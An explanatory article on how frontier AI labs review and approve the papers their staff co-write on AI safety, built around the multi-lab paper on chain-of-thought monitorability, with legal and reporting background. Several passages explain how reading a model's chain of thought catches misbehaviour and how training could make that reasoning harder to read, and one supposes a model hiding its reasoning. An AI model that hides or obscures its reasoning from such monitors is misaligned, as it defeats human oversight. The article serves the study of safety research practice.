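# Employer Approval and Personal-Capacity Authorship in Cross-Lab AI Safety Papers

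## What a cross-lab safety paper is and who decides what it says

A cross-lab safety paper is about the risks of AI and has authors employed by at least two competing frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These companies usually review what their researchers want to publish and decide whether, when and in what form it may appear (publication approval). The researchers usually add an employer disclaimer, a statement that they write as individuals and that the text does not represent their employers. A prominent example is *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, which was published in July 2025 and has 41 authors.

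A chain of thought is the text a reasoning model writes, mostly in ordinary language, to work through a problem before it answers or acts. People or other programs can read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

Monitorability is the authors' word for how well such reading catches misbehaviour. They argue that it is possible because today's models can do only so much step-by-step computation without writing anything down, so on hard enough tasks the reasoning has to pass through the text. But they think monitorability could be lost. Heavier training on right answers alone may let the text drift away from readable English. Developers may train the text itself to look tidy or harmless, which makes it a poorer guide to the computation behind it, and training aimed only at the final answers can have a similar effect indirectly. New model designs may reason in internal numbers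 instead of words.

Korbak and colleagues therefore mainly recommend that the companies building the models "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability" (CoT is short for chain of thought). They want developers to build standard tests of monitorability, to publish the results in system cards (the documents that companies release alongside a model) for as long as the tests have safety value, and to weigh the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. A company whose model became harder to read during training might go back to an earlier version, or it might decide that a large improvement in the model's behaviour justifies a small loss of readability. Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether companies should show users the chain of thought, since public display could push a company to train the text to look safe. They also warn that firm promises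 to preserve readability could hinder better safety methods.

The request is mild enough that a company could let its staff sign it without having changed how it trains models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since discussed the subject in their system cards, as Korbak noted later in 2025 in his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

Of the 41 authors, 23 worked at four frontier labs: eleven at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and one at Meta. The technology companies Amazon, Scale AI and Magic employed one each. Six worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The remaining nine came from universities and small research organisations. Apollo Research and Redwood Research had two each, and METR, the Center for AI Safety and the AI Futures Project had one each. The other two were Owain Evans of Truthful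 AI and Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and the institute Mila. Four more people are listed as expert endorsers, who support the paper but are not authors: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

Some of the lab authors were very senior, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Their employers were competing for researchers at the time. TechCrunch (2025) reported in its story on the paper that Meta was luring researchers away from the other three labs with million-dollar offers.

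An affiliation line shows where an author worked at publication, and it can leave out other roles. The paper lists Dan Hendrycks under the Center for AI Safety, but Nolan (2025), in *Researchers from top AI labs including Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic warn*, pointed out that he also advised xAI, another AI developer. Tomek Korbak, who worked at the UK institute when the paper came out, had moved to OpenAI by November.

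### Papers, letters and company statements

Readers easily confuse cross-lab papers with several other kinds of document that carry the same company names. A useful way to tell them apart is to check who had to agree to the wording.

OpenAI published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a single-lab paper on the same subject, on its own website in December 2025. A paper like this needs approval from only one employer, which can have the text rewritten or block publication altogether. The paper has no co-authors elsewhere who could continue without the company.

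The organisers of an open letter generally settle the text before collecting signatures, so signatories can only accept or decline it. Signatories may be people or firms. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Goudarzi (2023) wrote that they signed as individuals, though some of them ran AI companies. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed a letter as firms, warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

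An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, publishes in the name of the association. Readers of its reports have to ask what the association as a whole stands behind, whatever the individual writers think. Reports from expert meetings are closer to cross-lab papers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, all in their individual capacities. It lists the steering committee separately from the writing team, which includes nobody who works for a frontier lab, so readers can see who wrote the text, as they can't with most cross-lab papers.

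A joint company statement is different from a cross-lab paper. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI each posted a text announcing that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two texts are identical except that each company put its own name first. Neither lists authors or includes a disclaimer. "We" refers to the two firms, which say they are moving their own systems to newer encryption standards by the first half of 2027. This is a company-level commitment, meaning an undertaking that people entitled to speak for a company issue in its name. Each firm presumably had a veto over every sentence, and both consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

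Companies can also cooperate without publishing a joint text. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems in the summer of 2025 and then wrote about it on their separate blogs, so each company controlled its own wording.

A lab can keep its own employees off the author list of a cross-lab paper, but it usually can't stop the other authors from publishing it.

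### From outline to publicity

Korbak and colleagues did not publish a statement of who contributed what or an account of employer review. The usual order of events is still fairly easy to describe, though work on a real paper will repeat some of the steps.

Someone first has to propose the paper, sketch its argument and decide whom to invite. These organisers have more freedom to shape the paper than anyone will have later, because there is no wording to defend and nobody has threatened to leave. For the chain-of-thought paper, they appear to have been the two first authors, Korbak and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research. Korbak later said he wrote it with Balesni, with advice from Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, whom the paper lists as its senior authors. On this account, the main drafters worked outside the frontier labs.

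That arrangement gives the labs some influence before any reviewer reads the draft or any company official gets involved. An adviser who knows what the employer would refuse can steer the outline away from it, making the paper different from the one the drafters might have written alone.

The lead authors decide what goes into the draft. Once they circulate it for comments, co-authors can propose changes, argue for them, and take their names off if they lose the argument. It is impossible to tell how much the other 36 authors did. They are listed in two alphabetical groups of eighteen, one before the senior authors and one after, with no explanation of the split. Some may have rewritten whole passages, while others may have just read a late draft and agreed to it. Expert endorsers have even less say than co-authors. They may suggest changes, but their role is to lend their names, which they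 can refuse to do.

The next step is each employer's approval. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that getting papers approved there had become considerably harder over several years, so the eleven DeepMind authors very probably had to go through such a process. Shah, who heads the company's work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI, gave one reason for this caution in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that Google is "very paranoid" about anything it says it is doing.

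A reviewer at one lab has no direct power over a text that people at a dozen other organisations also wrote. What the reviewer can do is refuse permission for the lab's own employees to appear, or grant it on condition that the lead authors make certain changes. The lead authors then have to choose between their wording and those names. (Confidential material is an exception. An employer can usually insist that its secrets come out of the draft, whoever else has signed.)

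The difficulty of the choice depends on whose names would be lost. If Google DeepMind had refused approval, the chain-of-thought paper would have lost more than a quarter of its authors, including one of its three senior advisers. Meta had only one author, so a single refusal would have taken the company off the paper, and the press could no longer have counted it among the labs behind the warning. An employer's only formal power is to remove names, but the threat of doing so can change the text if the lead authors care enough about keeping them.

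Once the approvals are in, the lead authors finalize the author list. Anyone who cannot accept the final text, or whose employer cannot, withdraws their name from the list (name withdrawal). The text need not change, so that person's ideas can stay in the paper.

The lead authors then post the paper as a preprint, without waiting for a journal's referees. Employer approval therefore matters more than in ordinary academic publishing, because the companies' reviewers may be the only people outside the author list who could have stopped the paper. Authors can post a corrected version later, but a company that changes its mind cannot recall the copies already in circulation. The most it can do is press its employees to take their names off the next version.

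Publicity comes too late to change a paper's text, but it affects who gets the credit. Baker told TechCrunch that publishing such a position paper was "a mechanism to get more research and attention on this topic", which is a researcher's aim and doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. VentureBeat, however, described Korbak and colleagues as more than 40 researchers "across these competing companies", although 18 of the 41 worked elsewhere. Employers also take some of the credit. The UK AI Security Institute lists the paper among its own research, and Scale AI, which had one of the 41 authors, lists it among its papers.

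### Permission and agreement

OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer put their names to a recommendation about how companies like OpenAI should train their models. Their employer very likely had the chance to object, yet the authors state that the views are their own and not necessarily those of their institutions. It is hard to see who speaks for a lab on a question of research if not the people who direct its research, and if they do speak for it, the disclaimer starts to look like a formality.

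A company can permit a paper without agreeing with it. A reviewer who finds no trade secrets or legal problems in a draft can approve it without having any opinion about chains of thought. Senior people can also hold views that their company has never adopted. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the opinions in the interview were "mine alone", and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that Shah might sound more like a press release when representing Google DeepMind. But a reviewer may also ask the writers to soften a verb or remove a paragraph, and the company then helps shape a text that officially does not express its views.

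This leaves two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is what review removes, softens or delays, and whose judgment the final wording reflects. The second is whether the paper obliges the companies to do anything, or gives outsiders good reason to expect anything of them. A lab could edit a draft heavily without taking on any obligation, or it could approve a draft without reading it and then, by advertising the paper as its own, lead people to think it had made a promise.

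## How employers approve research papers

A company can control what its researchers publish because they signed contracts with it, it owns much of what they produce at work, and it can dismiss them. This control mostly extends to what they write as individuals in their own time.

### Where the employer's power comes from

People who join an AI company normally promise to keep its unpublished information secret, even after they leave. A researcher who describes an unreleased training method breaks that promise even if they wrote the paper on a Sunday, and trade secret law would often let the company sue even without a contract. But the duty covers only information, so it doesn't restrict arguments that rest on published results, as much of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* does. However, a lab researcher's opinions usually come partly from work. Someone who has watched a model's reasoning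 become harder to read during training may write, in general terms, that this could happen, and a reviewer can fairly ask where the idea came from.

American copyright law treats the employer as the author when an employee writes something within the scope of the job, and British law similarly gives the employer the copyright. To decide what falls within the job, American courts ask whether the company hired the person for that kind of work, whether the work took place mainly in working hours and at the workplace, and whether the employee meant it at least partly to serve the employer. A safety researcher who writes about AI safety at home in their own time meets the first test but not the second, so a court could go either way. If an accountant at the same company wrote the same paper, the accountant would almost certainly own the copyright.

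Even when an employer owns its employee's share of the copyright in a joint paper, that gives it little power to block the paper. Copyright protects wording but not ideas, so the other authors can make the same argument in new sentences. In the United States they may not need to rewrite it, because each co-owner of a jointly written work can publish it without the others' permission, provided they share any profits with the other co-owners. Britain requires every co-owner's consent, which in principle gives Google DeepMind more power to block papers that its London staff help to write.

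Employment contracts usually transfer inventions to the company too. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, makes an exception for inventions that employees develop entirely in their own time, without the company's equipment or trade secrets. The exception doesn't apply if the invention relates to the employer's business or research, so it does little for AI researchers who also work on AI in their own time. The clause matters more for papers that introduce a new method than for position papers, which contain hardly anything to patent.

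Employers can use dismissal in the most cases, since it doesn't require any claim to the text. Most American employees work at will, which means the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't illegal. The constitutional right to free speech restrains governments, so it generally doesn't protect employees who contradict a private employer. California protects political activity and talk about working conditions, but a recommendation about how to train models would rarely count as either. British employees with enough service can challenge a dismissal as unfair, but they would struggle if they had published against a clear instruction. A researcher who loses the job also loses any unvested shares (those not yet earned through time served), which at a frontier lab can be worth far more than the salary.

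A paper written at the weekend may therefore belong entirely to its author, contain nothing confidential, and still need the employer's permission in practice. The company couldn't get the paper taken down, but it could penalize the author heavily for publishing it.

### What reviewers look for

Companies seldom publish who judges what, so some of the division of labour described below is a guess based on how large firms usually work.

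The least controversial check is for trade secrets and patentable ideas, which lawyers and the authors' own managers are best placed to spot. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reports that eight current and former Google employees told Reuters the company's standard review looked for such disclosures. Patent concerns mostly affect when a paper is published. In Europe, publishing an invention before applying for a patent normally forfeits the right to one, while American law allows a one-year grace period. A lawyer who has no objection to a paper's content might therefore hold it for a few weeks while colleagues file the application.

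Labs also worry about secrets in outsiders' papers. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators of AI could publish, because of trade secrets. This matters for cross-lab papers because some authors who don't work for a lab test models for one. Apollo Research and METR both evaluate frontier models, and staff from both co-wrote the chain-of-thought paper. Such authors may need a lab's consent to use something they learned during testing.

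Lawyers also look for sentences that could hurt the company in court or with a regulator, even if the science is sound. In 2020, Google researchers showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from its training material. After company review, they removed a passage suggesting that the kind of product their employer makes might break copyright and privacy law, a source told Reuters. The published paper still included the finding about personal data.

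Communications staff are responsible for the company's reputation. Three former researchers said that Google DeepMind was especially reluctant to release papers that made its Gemini model look bad beside others, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which carried the opening of a Financial Times report. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cited the same report as saying that DeepMind had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One staff member attributed this to a fear of looking hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws. If these accounts are right, a cross-lab paper that ranked the companies' models would be difficult to get through any of their reviews, even at the company whose model ranked first.

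Policy staff, who deal with governments, need to know whether a paper recommends something that the company is arguing against elsewhere, or that a legislator might quote. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to publish monitorability scores in system cards, and legislators could easily turn that request into a legal requirement. Research on jobs raises the same problem. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, some experts and insiders told WIRED anonymously in 2025 that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred to release positive findings.

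Competitive advantage is a broader reason to withhold a paper than trade secrecy, because it can cover the kind of result a company once published. The standard example is Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," a DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times. Judging whether a paper would help rivals requires knowing what they are working on, so the reviewer is presumably a research leader or someone close to the product.

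The last common reason for holding back a paper is that it might help people do harm. OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full model until November, citing the danger of fake news and spam. Judging such risks is a job for safety and security staff, and *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) proposes that labs give it to a standing board drawn from those teams. Authors would answer a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing. The lab would time-stamp any findings it withheld and keep them in a private archive so that it could release them later. One of the paper's arguments for caution is that publication can't be undone, while a company that waits can still publish later.

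Wasil and colleagues also give the opposing argument that outside researchers can't find flaws in work they never see. This is a serious problem for safety research in particular. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company that cites danger is really worried about its competitors, because the paper goes unpublished either way.

### Google's rules in 2020 and 2021

Google's procedure is more publicly documented than any other lab's, mostly because a dispute over the paper "Stochastic Parrots" led staff and managers to describe it in detail in December 2020. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, wrote to staff that every paper going outside the company had to pass review. Authors had to give two weeks' notice, and a team from several departments would read the paper and could ask for changes or decide that it was unsuitable for submission. Platformer printed Dean's message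 in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

Google authors entered their papers in an internal system called PubApprove. According to a letter from Google employees, reported by VentureBeat (2020), nearly 30 colleagues had assessed the disputed paper before it was entered there, and a subject expert and the lead researcher's manager had approved it. The letter's authors considered this review ample. Managers senior to all of these reviewers later overruled them and told the Google authors to retract the paper or remove their names.

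Staff also disputed how strictly the company normally applied its rules. Vice reported that the same letter contained internal data showing that most approvals came just before a conference deadline and 41 percent came after it. Information Age quoted Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, as writing that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Dean had cited gaps in the paper's literature review as a reason for rejecting it. These accounts come from people who had taken a side, and Le Roux could speak only for his own papers. If the accounts are roughly right, though, managers rarely enforced the rule but could do so when they disliked a paper.

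That June, Google had added another review, for "sensitive topics", which required researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before taking up certain subjects, including facial analysis, emotion detection, and the sorting of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Internal web pages listed dozens more, including China, Israel, the oil industry, Covid-19, self-driving vehicles, content recommendation systems, and bias in Google's own services. On one page, Google justified the policy by saying that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", according to the Reuters report in Insurance Journal.

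This changed research more than adding a reviewer at the end would have, because researchers had to talk to the communications department before they had any results. A project dropped at that stage leaves no draft to compare with a published version. Reuters found that on at least three papers, reviewers had asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light. Dean said the division produced more than 1,000 projects that year, including over 200 on responsible AI. Three is a small share, but Reuters could count only the cases it heard about, and no one outside Google knows how many ideas researchers dropped.

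In February 2021 Google promised to change the procedure by mid-year, as ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reported from a recording of a staff meeting. Dean said there that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". Teams were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and the research division's chief operating officer said that most papers would need no extra vetting. Zoubin Ghahramani, whom Dean had asked to clarify the rules, said that Google had to get comfortable with research that criticised it.

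Google describes another route to review in an undated summary of how it applies its AI Principles, its published ethical guidelines. Reviewers look at new research papers alongside product ideas and consult specialists in privacy, security and fairness. Decisions that could affect several products go to a council of senior executives.

### Google DeepMind since 2025

Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind in 2023. Staff accounts suggest that concern about reputation then gave way to concern about rivals. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former research scientists, that DeepMind had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before release. Two people said that researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

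*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts DeepMind's reply that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. This reply did not deny the embargo. The seven scientists were anonymous, but Carlini's account, given under his own name, supports theirs, so the general picture is probably right. It is much less clear what counts as strategic, or who decides.

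An embargo is especially awkward for a paper with authors at several companies, because those outside DeepMind have to wait half a year or publish without their DeepMind colleagues. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* came out only three months after the Financial Times story, with its DeepMind authors listed. Most likely, reviewers didn't class it as strategic, since it reveals no new technique and a competitor would learn mainly that DeepMind's researchers were urging caution.

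Researchers who dislike the rules can leave, which limits the employer's power when rivals are eager to hire them. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks AI staff, calculated that DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one it lost in the spring of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Fortune that the decline had coincided with the stricter publication rules. However, a quarter of those who left in the final year went to Anthropic, which isn't known for publishing everything either. Current and former staff also told Nolan about other changes during the same period, including large cash offers, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies that were about to go public. The figures don't show how much each of these contributed to the decline.

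### OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft

OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less over time because of safety and security concerns, but to share more research on safety and policy. The best evidence that it has a formal review comes from Miles Brundage, who led its policy research and then advised its executives on preparing for highly capable AI. When he resigned in October 2024, he said the company's output was "reviewed from so many different angles" that he could no longer publish on everything he thought important. He added in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he had helped write several versions of the publication policy and considered some limits reasonable, which makes his account more credible.

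Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that communications staff had increasing influence. People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how common this is. One researcher there has written that he never met any resistance to work that drew attention to extreme risks, and a former colleague replied that they had met it on several projects. The researcher also gave a more mundane reason for the small number of papers: OpenAI rewards people much more for putting things into products than for publishing. A lab may therefore publish nothing on a subject because nobody found the time.

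Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had been unusually free to publish, but The Information reported in autumn 2025 that its papers now had to go through additional review. Meta wanted the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab, was upset enough to tell colleagues that he might resign as its chief scientist. A Meta spokesperson responded that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", as heise online's *FAIR* reported. Both accounts may well be true, because extra review can delay and discourage researchers without ending in a refusal.

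Much less is known about Anthropic's approval process. The company said in 2023 that it rarely published work on AI capabilities because it didn't want to speed up progress. Outsiders can infer from this which papers to expect from Anthropic, but not who reads a safety paper before release, how long that takes, or what an author can do about a refusal. Neither Microsoft nor its staff has given a widely known account of its approval process comparable to the ones from Google.

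### What the law protects

OpenAI came under public scrutiny in May 2024 for having required departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused stood to lose shares that had already vested. Such a non-disparagement agreement goes further than a duty of confidentiality because it also covers true criticism based only on public information. It could stop someone who has moved to a university or a rival lab from co-writing a critical paper years later. Kokotajlo refused to sign. Whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate, and OpenAI has since removed the policy, as The Information reported.

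A similar argument broke out at Google DeepMind in November 2026. According to Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, staff in London objected that a clause in their contracts kept them from telling the public what they knew about AI. InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the original Washington Post story, adds that most of them had signed the clause on joining and that dozens had discussed it in an internal group. Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, but the older contracts remained in dispute.

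It is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause. British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, but only some kinds of speech qualify. One employee thought the clause existed mainly to intimidate people. It could do that even if it were never tested in court, since a researcher deciding whether to sign a critical paper is unlikely to pay for a legal opinion first.

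In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. They still had a duty of confidentiality.

The most ambitious demands came from employees. In June 2024 thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and DeepMind's Neel Nanda signed by name, and both later co-wrote the chain-of-thought paper. The letter asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements that cover risk, to set up an anonymous way of reporting concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets. It also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about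 risks after these channels had failed. These commitments would have given staff something close to a right to publish safety papers, but no company had to agree to them.

California passed a narrower rule in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The act bars developers of frontier models from using contracts or company policies to stop certain employees from reporting dangers, and from retaliating against those who do. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from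 a single incident.

They must also make the report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists, co-authors at another lab, or readers of a preprint.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) follows the same pattern. Staff may go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate against anyone who does so in good faith. Unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, counts as misconduct. According to an appendix, EU law may protect public disclosure in a few situations, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, rated the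 policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's, so lab employees probably can't expect much more freedom from a written policy.

SB 53 offers little protection for publishing a paper. Suppose an OpenAI researcher discovers that a model is hiding its reasoning in a way that could lead to a catastrophe. If her job is to manage such risks, she can tell the attorney general, and the company is not allowed to punish her for it. SB 53 doesn't protect her if she posts the same finding as a preprint. Most safety papers don't report anything of the kind. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argues that developers in general may be about to lose something useful, which is neither a violation of the act nor a specific danger at one company. Nothing in SB 53 prevents an employer from refusing to approve such a paper.

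In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI to withdraw its image generator, DALL-E 3, because he had found a way around its safeguards. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did. But over the next few months, while still working for Microsoft, he took the same complaint to US senators and the Federal Trade Commission. Even if SB 53 had existed then, it would not have protected the LinkedIn post.

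## How several employers' reviews change a joint paper

A lab's review can affect a joint paper in five ways. The lab can refuse permission, which takes its employees off the paper or, if their coauthors can't manage without them, ends the project. It can demand edits in return for approval. It can delay the paper, on purpose or because nobody has found time to read the draft. Researchers who know what their company dislikes may choose safer topics. If they do take on an awkward subject, they may censor themselves by leaving out whatever they expect a reviewer to object to.

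Outsiders can detect some of these effects much more easily than others. A refusal may leave a company missing from the author list, although the organisers may never have invited anyone from it. A paper that tests models two generations old and cites nothing from the past six months may have been delayed by employer review, or its authors may just have been slow.

Edits made during employer review are hard to find. Preprint servers keep every version of a paper, but employers review the draft before the first version is posted, so that version usually already includes the changes. An outsider needs a leaked earlier draft to see what was removed. A shift towards safer topics is visible only across hundreds of papers. The only evidence of self-censorship is what researchers say about themselves, usually after they have left their employer, so it could be the most common of the five effects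 and still have the least evidence.

### Four labs reviewing one draft

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a paper has authors from four labs and includes a claim that companies find uncomfortable. Each lab has an 80 percent chance of accepting the claim. If the labs decide independently, the chance that all four accept it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent, so a claim that would usually pass at any one lab will more likely than not be rejected by at least one of the four. If the draft contains three such claims, also decided independently, the chance that all three survive is about 7 percent.

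The same arithmetic applies to timing. If each lab clears a draft within a month with probability 0.7, all four do so with probability 0.24. If a lab that hasn't answered has the same 0.7 chance of clearing the draft in each later month, the probability that all four have cleared it rises to 0.69 after two months and 0.90 after three. In practice, one review can restart another, because an edit that satisfies the first lab's lawyers may have to go back to the other three. Waiting also doesn't help with a claim that a lab has firmly rejected.

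Real labs don't decide independently, because their lawyers worry about the same regulators and the same kinds of lawsuit. A claim that troubles one lab will probably trouble the others. Suppose each lab accepts the easy half of claims with probability 0.95 and the hard half with probability 0.65. Each lab still accepts 80 percent of claims, but the probability that all four accept a given claim is 0.50, up from 0.41 if they decided independently. If the labs always agreed, it would be 0.80, the same as with a single review.

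Objections can also overlap less than chance would predict. When a sentence ranks the companies' models, the company ranked last objects, and a different company may object to the next sentence. If each of the four labs accepts 80 percent of claims and no two ever object to the same one, all four will accept only 20 percent. The joint acceptance rate can therefore lie anywhere between 20 and 80 percent, depending on how much the objections overlap. It is probably above the 41 percent expected by chance for general warnings about AI, and it may well be below that for comparisons between companies.

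All of these figures assume a text that every lab approves, but the other authors can publish without a lab that refuses. If the lead authors never give way, the disputed claim always appears, but at least one lab is missing from the author list 59 percent of the time. If they always give way, the claim is cut 59 percent of the time. If they give way in half of the disputes, it appears about 70 percent of the time.

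An employer's influence over a joint paper depends a lot on how much the lead authors value having its employees' names on it. Well-known names matter a great deal for a position paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* drew attention partly because OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it, and the same argument from its two first authors alone would have drawn less. Losing a famous author matters less for an experimental paper, because other people can repeat the experiment. Employers therefore probably have more influence over joint recommendations than over joint findings.

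### Three papers at Google

The most direct evidence of edits comes from the three Google papers in the Reuters report of December 2020, which Insurance Journal carried.

One paper was about recommendation systems, the software that decides what people see next on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. A researcher later wrote back to the reviewers that the authors had "updated to remove all references to Google products". The draft had mentioned YouTube and raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, and offer too little variety. Reuters found that the published version said the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". It also credited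 no Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why.

This is the best documented of the three cases because Reuters saw the draft. But the story quotes only fragments, so readers can't tell whether the published paper raises the same worries elsewhere in milder words.

A second paper, on AI that understands a foreign language, originally referred to mistakes by Google Translate. According to one source, the authors softened this at the reviewers' request. They still wrote that they had used Google Translate, and in a separate sentence that part of their method was to "review and fix inaccurate translations". A careful reader could infer that Google Translate made mistakes, but could not quote the paper as saying so.

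The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, is about models that reproduce their training data. It was also a cross-lab paper, with authors at Google, OpenAI, Apple and several universities, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-2. One Google employee called the review a "long-haul", and the researchers and reviewers exchanged more than 100 emails. The authors removed a passage about legal risks under copyright and privacy law, which changed the paper for all of them, including those whom Google did not employ.

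Those co-authors could still write about the law elsewhere. That same month, four of them published an article on the blog of Berkeley's AI research group about whether a model that repeats copyrighted text might infringe copyright. Google's reviewers had changed the paper but had not kept the subject from the public, although fewer people probably read the blog post.

Google declined to comment, and the accounts of the second and third papers' drafts each come from one person. Across the cases, the authors removed the same kind of material: product names, product faults and legal exposure. They kept the scientific finding in at least the third paper.

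### Topics that companies avoid

Counting papers can help show whether companies avoid certain subjects. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) started with 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to read titles and abstracts, and identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 corporate and 795 academic. They then searched for keywords related to high-stakes problems with deployed AI, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial advice, hallucinations and copyright.

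Only 4 percent of the corporate papers dealt with these problems, compared with 6 percent of the academic ones. Companies concentrated on testing models and shaping their behaviour before release. Strauss and colleagues also found that bias research now gets attention only from academics. They suggest that companies have little reason to investigate or publicise problems that could hurt sales or attract regulation.

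The gap between 4 and 6 percent is small. If the percentages refer to the safety papers alone, they amount to roughly 15 corporate papers and 48 academic ones, so the gap could be chance. University researchers don't need a company's approval, and they neglected these subjects almost as much. But companies hold nearly all the data on how people use their products, so one might expect them to publish more about it than universities do.

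The method also has some weaknesses. A keyword search of abstracts misses papers that discuss a problem only in the body, and Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies report some of their own testing. They also studied only published work, so they cannot tell whether a reviewer stopped a paper or nobody wanted to write it. A team that loses half its members will also publish less, whatever the reviewers do. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI, about 16 remained.

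Accounts from people who left OpenAI provide some of the information missing from the counts. Miles Brundage's is the most useful because he published it himself. He complained that "the constraints have become too much," referring to the range of subjects he could cover, but did not say that anyone had changed his words. He also said he was leaving because he lacked time for research he thought important, wanted to be less biased about the company, and had finished much of what he had set out to do there. He could not say which reason mattered most. He hoped to publish another paper with OpenAI soon. The company did not respond when Business Insider asked about his departure.

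The evidence about Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in September 2025, is less direct. According to eWeek's summary of reporting by WIRED, he wrote in an internal farewell message that his team was torn between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". This wording comes from people who described the message to WIRED, not from a statement that Cunningham published. At least one other member of the team had left in the preceding months.

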